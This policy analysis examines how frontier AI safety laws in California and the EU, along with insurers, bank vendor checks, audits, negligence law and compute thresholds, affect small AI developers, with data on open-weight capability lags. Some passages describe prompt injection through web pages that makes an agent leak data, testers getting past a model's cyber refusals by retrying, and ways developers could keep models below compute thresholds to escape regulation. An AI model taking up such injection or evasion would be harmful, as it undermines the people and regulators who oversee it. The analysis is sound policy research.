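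Institutions can also look for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Certification requires an outside audit. A bank that can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts may decide not to buy.

A small developer that wants such a customer has to produce the card, accept the terms and perhaps pay for the audit. These requirements are stronger than any in the usage policies because they affect how the developer runs its own business. But the questions are mostly about risks to the bank. A model card describes a model's data, uses, biases, errors and limitations. A vendor can write an accurate one for a system that reads loan applications without ever testing whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. An ISO certificate covers the vendor's management and doesn't show that a particular model is safe.

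Banks also have limited power over large AI vendors. In their reply to the consultation, the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) ask supervisors to recognise that banks have limited ability to vet, control and monitor AI vendors, partly because there are so few large providers. These lobby groups want lighter rules, but their point about concentration is plausible, since a bank can't easily threaten to leave one of the few companies with a leading model. Small vendors may face tougher negotiations because they are easier to replace. The consultation report also calls for institutions to plan for losing an important AI provider, possibly by arranging an alternative. Small developers with good paperwork could fill that role.

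The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published the final version of its report on responsible AI adoption on 15 October, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The report is not binding, and the Board says it is not meant to create an international standard, but the law firm Skadden expects it to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). American supervisors have been more hesitant. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers point out that US guidance on managing model risk, revised in April 2026, expressly excludes generative AI and AI agents. Banks still have to manage suppliers in general, but this guidance gives them no particular reason to question the maker of a language model.

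Proportionality weakens the route further. The Financial Stability Board lets small or simple institutions adapt the practices or use only the relevant ones, and it expects less for low-risk uses. A small developer that sells to credit unions may therefore receive only a short questionnaire. The case study shows that some large banks ask these questions, but it doesn't record how many small developers changed anything in response.

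A law can also require vendors to give buyers documents, regardless of the buyers' bargaining power. From January 2027, a Colorado law will require developers of certain automated decision tools to give the companies using them documents on training data, known limitations and proper use. A small lender using such a tool will then be entitled to information it might not have been able to demand.

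### Sustainability reporting and the cap on questions

An EU law for large companies has already led them to ask small ones for information. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, required large companies to report on their environmental and social effects, including those in their supply chains. The European Commission expected it to cover nearly 50,000 companies.

A carmaker covered by the directive might have to report the emissions from making the parts it buys. It would then ask its suppliers for figures, including a family firm with 80 employees that the directive did not bind. The firm could refuse, but it might lose the carmaker as a customer.

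Small suppliers complained that every large customer sent its own form. If a supplier has 30 such customers and each form takes eight hours, it spends 240 hours a year on them, or six working weeks. Sending every customer the same report would save 200 hours if the report took 40 hours to write.

The original directive was meant to prevent this by barring the official reporting standards from requiring large companies to collect more information from small ones than a simpler standard for small companies would cover. But this limited only the standards, so a customer could still ask for more in a contract. In early 2026 the EU closed this gap as part of a wider cutback. The directive now covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, and suppliers with up to 1,000 employees may refuse requests that go beyond a voluntary standard. The version the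 Commission recommended in 2025 has 20 disclosures, 11 of them in a basic module.

The change in the law is good evidence that the pressure was real and widespread. The size of the burden is less certain, because many estimates came from business groups that wanted the rules cut. Answering a form is also a weak way of adopting a standard, since a supplier can report its emissions to 30 customers without reducing them.

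The European directive strongly affected small suppliers because it made large companies report on their suppliers, and those reports would have had gaps without the suppliers' figures. The frontier AI laws don't do this. California's law makes a developer report on its own models, but it doesn't require a company that buys AI to find out whether its vendor has a safety framework. If a future law required large buyers to check, the European experience suggests that small developers would soon receive many questionnaires and ask legislators for a cap or a single form. The Financial Stability Board already suggests that banks, authorities and vendors develop AI cards for the financial sector, which might avoid some of the duplication.

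### Insurers' conditions

An insurer that pays when an AI product causes harm has a reason to care how the developer tests it. Published frameworks and incident reports from developers bound by the requirements could help insurers learn which precautions matter. Insurers could then ask a small developer whether it takes those precautions, and charge more or refuse cover if it doesn't.

Something like this happened with cyber insurance. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began requiring customers to use multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password. This measure was cheap, easy to check and clearly related to the losses.

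A few specialist firms have tried a similar approach in AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard. Other insurers have moved towards excluding AI risks altogether. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the developer to bear the loss itself but doesn't specify any changes to its practices.

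Insurance is also poorly suited to catastrophes. Suppose a small developer has a policy that pays up to $10 million, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model contributes to $1 billion of damage. The expected cost is $1 million a year to society but only $10,000 to the insurer. A safeguard that costs $50,000 and halves the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected damage, but it would save the insurer only $5,000, so the insurer has little reason to demand it.

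A developer can avoid an insurer's conditions by going uninsured, since California's frontier law does not require insurance. Insurers are more likely to influence a small developer through its customers, if a hospital or bank will not sign a contract without proof of insurance.

### When courts look at what others do

Someone harmed by a small developer's model could sue for negligence, but would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. To decide what was reasonable, a court can look at what others in the field do. The frontier laws make this easier because large developers must now publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A lawyer could show a jury those documents and ask why the defendant took none of the precautions they describe.

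In the best-known American case on this question, the tug *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had received weather warnings by radio and taken shelter. These two had no working radios. Their owner had not supplied them, and few tug owners did at the time.

The tug's owner could therefore argue that it had followed common practice. In 1932 a federal appeals court still held it liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but wrote that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Radios were cheap and reliable enough by then, and a tug's master needed the warnings.

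Common practice doesn't settle whether a small AI developer was negligent. The court must still ask what was reasonable for that developer and that model. Showing that no other company its size tests for dangerous abilities is therefore not a complete defence, but the developer also isn't automatically negligent because it does less than OpenAI.

Hand later expressed the question as a formula, in a 1947 case about another barge. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

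B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a developer could test its model for hacking skills and fix what it found for $60,000. If this would lower the chance of a $500 million loss by 1 in 5,000, the expected benefit is $100,000 and the developer should do it. If the model is so weak that the chance would fall by only 1 in 50,000, the benefit is $10,000 and skipping the test is reasonable. Courts rarely have numbers like these, but the example shows why a more capable model calls for more care, whatever the size of its developer.

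No court appears to have held a small developer to a larger one's safety framework. A plaintiff may also find it hard to prove that a missing test caused the harm, particularly if a criminal used the model and could have used another. A developer with $3 million in the bank can't pay for $500 million of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much less reason to be careful than the formula implies. The threat probably matters most to developers that have something to lose and expect to still be operating when the case is heard.

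### Audits open to any developer

A small developer that already takes precautions might want a way to prove it. In September 2026 California passed two laws on independent AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405, neither with a size threshold. Small developers can use the auditors these laws regulate as freely as large ones can, but the final text of SB 813 gives them far less reason to do so than the first drafts did.

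The bill originally offered a strong reward. Private organisations approved by the state attorney general would have certified AI models, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described the result as civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which preserves the successive versions, shows how the reward shrank:

| Version of SB 813 | What a developer gained in a lawsuit |
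|---|---|
| First AI version | Certification was a defence to liability |
| Next version | The court would presume reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise |
| Final law | An audit is relevant evidence, but does not decide the case |

The final law requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It has no certificates for models. A developer can pay one of these auditors at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire such an auditor, and failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not by itself make anyone liable. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety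 Risks* calls the framework voluntary.

A developer that is sued can still show the court an audit that followed one of these standards. The court must treat the audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, much as the *T.J. Hooper* decision treats common practice. This helps somewhat, but a developer could probably have presented a good audit as evidence without the law.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit". They must be independent of the company they audit, keep their records for ten years and state what they did not or could not check. They can't audit their own work, or assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months. Customers could then trust a small developer's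 audit more, though the stricter rules may raise its price.

AB 1405 and SB 813 offer limited help to developers that SB 53 doesn't cover, because both laws define a covered AI audit as one that examines the controls a company needs "for compliance with state law". A large frontier developer needs a safety framework to comply with SB 53, so an audit of that framework seems to qualify. A small developer doesn't need one, so if it pays someone to check its protections against biological misuse, that audit probably isn't covered, and AB 1405's rules on independence and record-keeping would not apply. An earlier version of SB 813 would have suited small developers better. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the final law leaves these out.

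The software industry group BSA warned that SB 813 could lead California away from international standards. That would hurt small developers most, because a second audit costs about the same whatever a company's revenue. But the law requires the agency to align its criteria with existing ones where practicable, and to let companies reuse audits they have already had.

Evidence of uptake cannot exist yet, because the agency has until 2028 just to set the criteria. The market for audits may grow before then anyway, because Illinois requires the developers it covers to get outside evaluations. Their fees could pay for staff and methods that auditors later use for smaller clients. One policy analyst told MLex (2026) that the Californian laws are a first step towards audit requirements, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If so, a small developer that expects to be covered has a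 reason to start preparing for audits early.

### Tests that somebody else has paid for

Small developers can also benefit from work that large ones do to comply. To show that a model can't help with a cyberattack, a large developer or a government institute has to write test tasks, build software to run them and work out how to get the best performance from the model. If it publishes that work, other developers can skip most of it. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has released its testing software, Inspect, for free.

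Shared tests and templates change the cost of compliance more than any exemption in the law does. In the earlier example, compliance cost a developer $2 million a year, or 40% of its $5 million revenue. If sharing cut this to $500,000, the share of revenue would fall to 10%. That is still a lot, but the developer might pay it to win one large customer.

Frontier laws may lead to more shared methods. California requires a large frontier developer to explain how it considers national and international standards and industry best practice, which gives those companies a reason to help write the standards. SB 813 also requires designated auditors to send the state and the legislature an annual summary of their standards and methods, though they may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details.

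Some of the most important tests will never be public. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain dangerous information, and a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to do well on them. A small developer would need a trusted organisation to run such tests for it. Skilled people are also harder to share than software, and an inexperienced team may get a reassuring result from a good test because it ran the test badly.

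This route helps developers that already want to test their models or that face pressure from a customer or insurer, but it doesn't oblige any developer to act. The best evidence that help makes a difference is still a single case, that of G42, which wrote one of the most complete frameworks with SaferAI's assistance.

### What spread from Sarbanes–Oxley

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act shows which parts of a demanding law other organisations tend to copy. Congress passed it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and it applies to companies that sell securities to the public. Executives must certify the accounts, an independent committee of the board must oversee the auditor, and managers must assess the company's internal controls. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Charities and private companies are exempt from nearly all of the Act, but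 its criminal bans on destroying documents and retaliating against whistleblowers do apply to them.

Many charities nevertheless had similar practices a few years later. *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (2007), Francie Ostrower's survey of more than 5,100 organisations for the Urban Institute, found that about two-thirds had recently had an outside audit and about half had a written conflict-of-interest policy. These practices were far more common among large charities than small ones.

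These figures don't measure the Act's effect, because donors and government funders required audits from many charities long before 2002, and a survey taken at one time can't separate old practices from new ones. The Act probably did contribute. Company directors often sit on charity boards and bring their routines with them, and accountants drew on the Act when advising charities. Private companies that hoped to sell shares or find a buyer had a reason to adopt the controls early.

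Governments helped too. In 2004 California passed a law requiring larger charities to have an audit committee, which extended the requirement in the same way that a country extends Basel rules by applying them to its domestic banks. The US tax authority took a milder approach. Since 2008 it has asked charities on their annual form whether they have policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers and keeping documents. No federal tax rule generally requires these policies, but the answers are public, and most boards dislike answering no.

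The expensive part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act spread much less. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and below the size at which the rules on internal controls first applied. The rules made companies report their earnings more cautiously, but they cost enough to lower the market value of small firms overall. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the requirement to get an auditor's opinion on their controls. Most exempt companies don't buy one, though some do.

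If small AI developers follow the same pattern, they will copy written policies and named responsibilities first, and costly testing last or never. The four small developers already fit this pattern, since their frameworks commit them to oversight more often than to thorough testing.

The AI field lacks two of the conditions that helped Sarbanes–Oxley spread to charities. Almost every charity of any size already had an accountant who knew the new rules and visited each year, but few small AI developers have a regular safety auditor. Charities also had an official form to which questions could be added, whereas no American authority receives an annual return from every AI developer. Setting one up would cost far less than extending all of SB 53.

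### Which Basel forces have a counterpart in AI

The routes above depend mostly on private companies and courts. Basel rules, by contrast, spread mainly because governments chose to adopt them. Their reasons included their banks' ambitions abroad, peer pressure and competition for investors, few of which exist in AI.

| What spread Basel rules | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| A host supervisor asks how a foreign bank is regulated at home | None |
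| National supervisors already license every bank | None in most countries |
| Regulators meet in networks and compare progress | A network of government AI institutes, most of which have no power over developers |
| Investors and rating agencies notice which rules a country uses | Published company grades, with no clear effect on the cost of funding |
| The IMF and World Bank assess countries' supervision | None |
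| Foreign banks want familiar rules before they open accounts | Large customers' questions to AI vendors |
| A ready-made text is available to copy | Published frameworks and California's law |

The lack of a host-country supervisor for AI developers may be the most important difference from banking. A government can improve its banks' chances of getting a licence in New York by adopting rules that the Federal Reserve recognises. A Canadian AI developer that sells to New York companies over the internet needs no such licence. No American official asks how Canada supervises the developer, so the Canadian government can't improve its developers' access to the American market by passing a frontier AI law.

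The EU's AI Act applies directly to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. This reaches foreign companies more reliably than asking whether they are supervised at home would, because it does not depend on their home governments. But it gives those governments no reason to supervise their developers, and developers below the Act's threshold for systemic risk still have only its lighter duties.

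Requirements for large banks were easy to extend to small ones because banks are licensed. A small bank in Kenya already had a supervisor that could inspect and close it, so the government only had to change the rules the supervisor enforced. Most governments would first have to find out which small AI developers exist.

Copying a ready-made text works about as well in AI as in banking, at least among governments. Many governments applied the Basel text to all their banks, but the American states that followed California's law also copied its narrow scope.

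The closest parallel to companies that buy AI is banks that hold accounts for other banks. But a bank's accounts abroad are hard to replace, while a small AI developer that loses one cautious customer can usually look for a less cautious one. Small developers would face much stronger pressure if most large buyers asked the same questions, as they did under the European sustainability rules.

### A developer that sells to no one

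A hypothetical company with 40 employees trains a 70-billion-parameter model on its own servers, publishes the weights for anyone to download, and is funded by grants and a little consulting. It falls below every American threshold and below the European threshold for systemic risk.

The smaller developer doesn't build on a frontier model, so no usage policy applies to it. It also rents no computing power, has no large customer to send it a questionnaire, and has no insurer to impose conditions on it. It could hire one of California's designated auditors, but the audit would cost money and bring in no sales.

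Large companies may still use a smaller developer's open-weight model, but they don't need to deal with the developer. The Financial Stability Board notes that banks distinguish between fully open-source models, models with open weights and those with restrictive licences, because each calls for different checks. A bank that downloads the weights can test the model and restrict its use internally. But it has no contract through which to ask for changes, and the developer may never learn of any problems the bank finds. Others can still download the same model and use it without the bank's precautions.

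The injured person could still sue, but they would have to trace the harm to this model, show that the developer should have foreseen it, and answer the argument that someone else misused or altered the weights. Even if they won, they might be unable to collect because the company had no money or was based abroad.

The website that hosts the weights could require a model card or test results before it lists a model. But the developer can switch hosts or host the weights itself, so whether anyone checks the model before release depends almost entirely on the developer. Free tests make checking cheaper, which helps if the developer already wants to know the results.

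## When uncovered developers reach frontier capabilities

If the 40-person company in the last example released a model that could break into a hospital's computers, the company's small size wouldn't limit the damage. A law that covers only large AI developers can still help if those developers reach dangerous capabilities first and others use that warning to prepare. Whether it helps depends on how quickly smaller developers catch up, and on whether a compute threshold still covers the dangerous models when they do.

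### How size relates to harm

A bank mostly harms others by failing to pay what it owes. If the small bank from the earlier example lost all its 100 million in assets, its 5 million of capital would absorb the first losses, so depositors and other creditors could lose at most 95 million. A bank a thousand times larger could cost its creditors a thousand times as much, and more firms would depend on it for payments and loans. A single bank's size is therefore a fair guide to the harm it could do, although small banks with a shared weakness can fail together.

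The harm someone can do with an AI model depends on the model's abilities and the target's defenses. A criminal who downloads a capable model can attack the same hospital whether the developer employs 40 people or 40,000. A large developer that keeps its model on its own servers may even be the safer source, because it can notice the attack and close the attacker's account.

Size matters more when the danger comes from many people relying on one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the most widely used AI systems to large financial institutions for this reason. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses use the same AI agent, an attacker who hides instructions in the web pages it reads could make it leak data or malfunction across the economy. This could happen even if the model can't design a weapon. A threshold based on revenue or number of users suits this danger quite well.

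A developer's number of users is a poor guide to its risk of deliberate misuse. Suppose one user in a million wants help with a serious attack. A developer with 100 million users would have about 100 such users, and one with 10,000 would probably have none. But people banned by the large developer will look for a model with weaker checks, so the small developer may attract more than its share of them. This is the AI version of leakage, and it can happen only if an uncovered model is capable enough to help with the attack.

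### How far other developers trail the frontier

Defenders of a narrow scope can reply that new dangers usually appear first in the most advanced models, so testing those models gives everyone else early warning. The best measurements of how early come from comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

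*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, where Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. In one of them, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because there were fewer of them than short tasks.

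These lags may not last. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with mixed results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Yet the model completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. Its test differs from AISI's, so the two figures can't show whether the gap has widened.

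Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. It finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months could be nearly eight. But testers often run open-weight models through outside companies whose setups may lower the models' scores, which would exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks.

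### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A software company with access to the best closed model can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model without safeguards. Four months may be enough to write the fix, but users also have to install it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

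Open-weight models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Seven months helps even less against biological threats, since a country is unlikely to develop, test and stockpile a vaccine in that time.

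Some dangers may appear first in less powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose most powerful model was trained without dangerous biological data, while a weaker model was trained with it. A small company could also train a specialised model on data that the large developers deliberately leave out. Testing only the large developers' models would then give little or no warning of the danger.

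The safeguards on open-weight models are often easy to remove or get around. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Such models are also getting easier to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. When someone runs a model at home, there is no cloud provider that could notice what the model is doing.

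### Open-weight does not mean uncovered

These lags don't directly measure how long uncovered developers take to catch up. OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models, and many of the strongest open-weight developers are large companies. Some of their models may also exceed the European compute threshold.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, gives enough detail to estimate the training compute of V4-Pro. The model uses 49 billion parameters for each token and learned from 33 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about

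6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is 97% of the European threshold for systemic risk. The model exceeds the threshold if later training made up more than 3% of its total training compute. Observers put the usual share at 10 to 20% in 2025.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a larger model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for each token. The model would pass the European threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training. The table's estimate for Kimi K3 assumes that it was trained on as many tokens as DeepSeek's model. Epoch AI made the other estimates.

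| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | European line (10^25) | American line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 9.7 × 10^24, pretraining only | Probably above | Below |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 2.1 × 10^25, if the assumption holds | Above | Below |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | Above | Below |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5 × 10^26, speculative | Above | Above |

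All three open-weight models are below the American threshold, and on this estimate GPT-5 is too. California's law would still cover OpenAI as a developer if it has trained any other model above 10^26 FLOP. The law would not cover DeepSeek or Moonshot unless they too had trained a model above that threshold.

### How a fixed compute threshold ages

Developers learn to get the same capability from less training compute. Suppose a capability currently requires k times the threshold, and the compute needed for it falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it requires k ÷ g^t times the threshold. It drops to the threshold when g^t = k, so

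t = ln(k) ÷ ln(g).

A capability that now takes 10^27 FLOP needs ten times the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the compute required falls by two-thirds each year, it will reach the threshold in ln(10) ÷ ln(3), or about 2.1 years.

| Compute needed now | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the threshold | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.25 years |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
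| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |

The slowest rate has the best support. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors from 5.3 down to 1.8, or a wait of 1.4 to 3.9 years for k = 10. A factor of 6 is slightly above that range, and 16 is far above it. Both are best read as scenarios in which progress has sped up since 2023, for example because developers now learn a lot from each other's models.

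Comparing two recent models can greatly exaggerate how fast compute efficiency is improving. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Grok 4 had about half a year earlier, with 86 times less estimated compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than a thousandfold each year, which is not credible. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used far more compute than it needed. Two models from the same developer make a fairer comparison. DeepSeek's R1 from May 2025 and V3.2 from December took almost the same compute, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the index rose from 142 to 146, which is within the margin of error.

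The formula gives the date when an efficient developer could train a model that has the capability but stays below the threshold. A small developer might do so later because it doesn't know the best methods or can't hire the people who do.

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 FLOP in 2023, no model on the market had reached it (Maldonado, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, as developers spend more on training. By then the law could cover a mediocre model that was trained inefficiently and miss a more capable one trained with less compute.

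### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Because the student learns from worked answers the teacher has already produced, it can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count all the compute they spend on a project, including compute used to train a teacher model for it. They use DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, but that figure left out the training of R1, the teacher model whose answers had improved V3.

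Whether a law covers a student model can depend on how much of the teacher's compute the law counts. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 billion tokens of training text for the student. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the European threshold. If training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, counting that too would put the student over every threshold.

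The preamble to the EU AI Act counts the generation of synthetic training data towards a model's compute, but it is less clear whether the teacher model's own training counts. California's definition mentions neither. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that legislators removed that provision in March 2026 and adopted California's language, which Illinois also uses. In all three states, a distilled model appears to be covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

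Distillation may spread some abilities more than others. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. According to The Decoder, this could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, leaving few answers to them to copy. If so, a covered developer's safeguards also slow the spread of dangerous skills to other developers. But Kimi K3 could be weaker at hacking for other reasons. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, doubts that distillation changed much, because a preliminary score puts the model exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

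### Starting from someone else's model

A developer can also start with an existing model and train it further. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American start-up Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. Another company, Thinking Machines, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model, Inkling.

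Under the European one-third rule for modified models, a company would have to use about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5 further before the rule applied to it, far more than most companies use for fine-tuning. California adds the compute of the original training run to that of any later training by another developer. Read literally, this could cover a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model if that model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it is not clear that the legislators intended this. The question will matter little in practice until an open-weight model exceeds that threshold.

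Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind free, open resources, because outsiders often can't find out how much was used. But they note that a developer could then use 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a base model, release it openly, add 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and count only the second amount. They suggest that regulators still count the compute behind anything the same developer, or a formal partner, released within about six months before the new project began. California's wording already seems to prevent this loophole when one company does all the training.

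### Using more compute for each answer

No threshold in the European or American laws counts the compute that a reasoning model uses to produce its answers. Running a capable model can also be cheap. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated network attack. At two operations per active parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 10^19 FLOP to process that many tokens, roughly a millionth of its training compute. AISI estimated the price at $1.19, compared with about $85 for the closed models it tested against.

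A thousand such attempts would still use only a thousandth of the training compute. They might succeed where a single attempt fails, as Kimi K3's one success in ten suggests. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" would have to be read quite broadly to include this kind of reasoning. He also thinks the European system relies in practice on officials knowing the few companies at the frontier. If companies no longer need huge training runs to reach the frontier, officials will have more companies to identify.

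### Is there evidence of deliberate avoidance?

There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer keeping a model below a legal compute threshold to escape regulation. Casper and colleagues describe several ways a developer could do this, but they present them as risks that good accounting rules could prevent. Their DeepSeek example shows how selective counting makes a model look cheap, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek was trying to avoid a law.

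It would be hard to prove that a developer stayed below 10^26 FLOP to avoid regulation, because developers have other reasons to train efficiently. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum that her company focused on efficiency because it did not have "the luxury to simply scale up compute". A company like hers would train below 10^26 FLOP even if no law set a threshold there.

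The bunching method that revealed avoidance among American banks would not work well in AI yet. There are too few large models, and outside estimates of their compute are too rough to distinguish 9 × 10^25 FLOP from 1.1 × 10^26. Researchers would need developers' own records. Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports that regulators can audit. Developers below the threshold would have to file them too, because otherwise the reports would leave out anyone who had avoided coverage.

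Developers could also disagree in good faith about which computation to count. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each and releases the best. Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would exclude the discarded versions, which leaves the model below the American threshold. Casper and colleagues would count all five, for a total of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold. They would exclude work done only to make a model safer, so that developers have no reason to skip it to stay below the threshold.

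### Updating the number

Regulators can change a threshold as training methods improve. The European Commission can already do this without a new law, while Maldonado notes that California requires only an annual reassessment. The difficulty is deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold.

To keep covering the same capability at g = 3, the American threshold would have to fall from 10^26 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. This would cover efficient models, but also many harmless ones. To keep covering only the few most advanced models, regulators would have to raise the threshold, and more of the efficient models would escape. A Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons, a law firm, that both problems were occurring, since many models were probably above the European threshold and DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier capabilities with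 less compute. He said that the Commission should adjust the threshold and supplement it with measures of capability.

An updated compute threshold still misses reasoning at the time of use and most fine-tuning, but developers can estimate before training begins whether the law will apply.

### Defining coverage by capability

A definition based on capabilities can cover a dangerous model regardless of how it was made. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI develop one and update it regularly. The EU already has part of this, since officials can designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

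When the frontier moves quickly, a law that covers only the most advanced models can exempt a new model that is about as capable as those it covered months earlier. GLM-5.2 was roughly as good at short hacking tasks in June 2026 as the leading closed models had been in February, so such a law could have covered the February models and exempted GLM-5.2. A fixed list of dangerous abilities avoids this problem, but regulators have to know which abilities to list.

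They also have to decide what counts as having the ability. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step attack on average, but finished it in only one of ten attempts. A rule that required a single success would cover the model, but one that required reliable success would not. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try again.

Someone must also test the model before its release. At AISI's prices, ten attempts at its network attack would cost no more than about $850 in computing for any of the models it priced. Most of the expense would be building the tests and paying people who know how to get the best performance from a model. A government institute could pay for this on behalf of small developers, but it would first have to learn that the model existed. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models doesn't yet cover open-source models.

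### Tying coverage to the developer

A test based on a company's research spending would cover an efficient model from a large developer, such as one of OpenAI's small reasoning models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect that legislators would have to update this test less often than a compute threshold.

A spending threshold is probably right if the goal is to keep track of the leading companies. It does little about a small company with a capable model, and it can become outdated just as a compute threshold can. If a capability requires $2 billion of research spending today and the cost halves every year, it will cost $1 billion in a year and less after that. Costs may fall more slowly than compute requirements, since researchers' salaries don't fall when training becomes more efficient, but a company that starts from an open-weight model avoids much of the expense.

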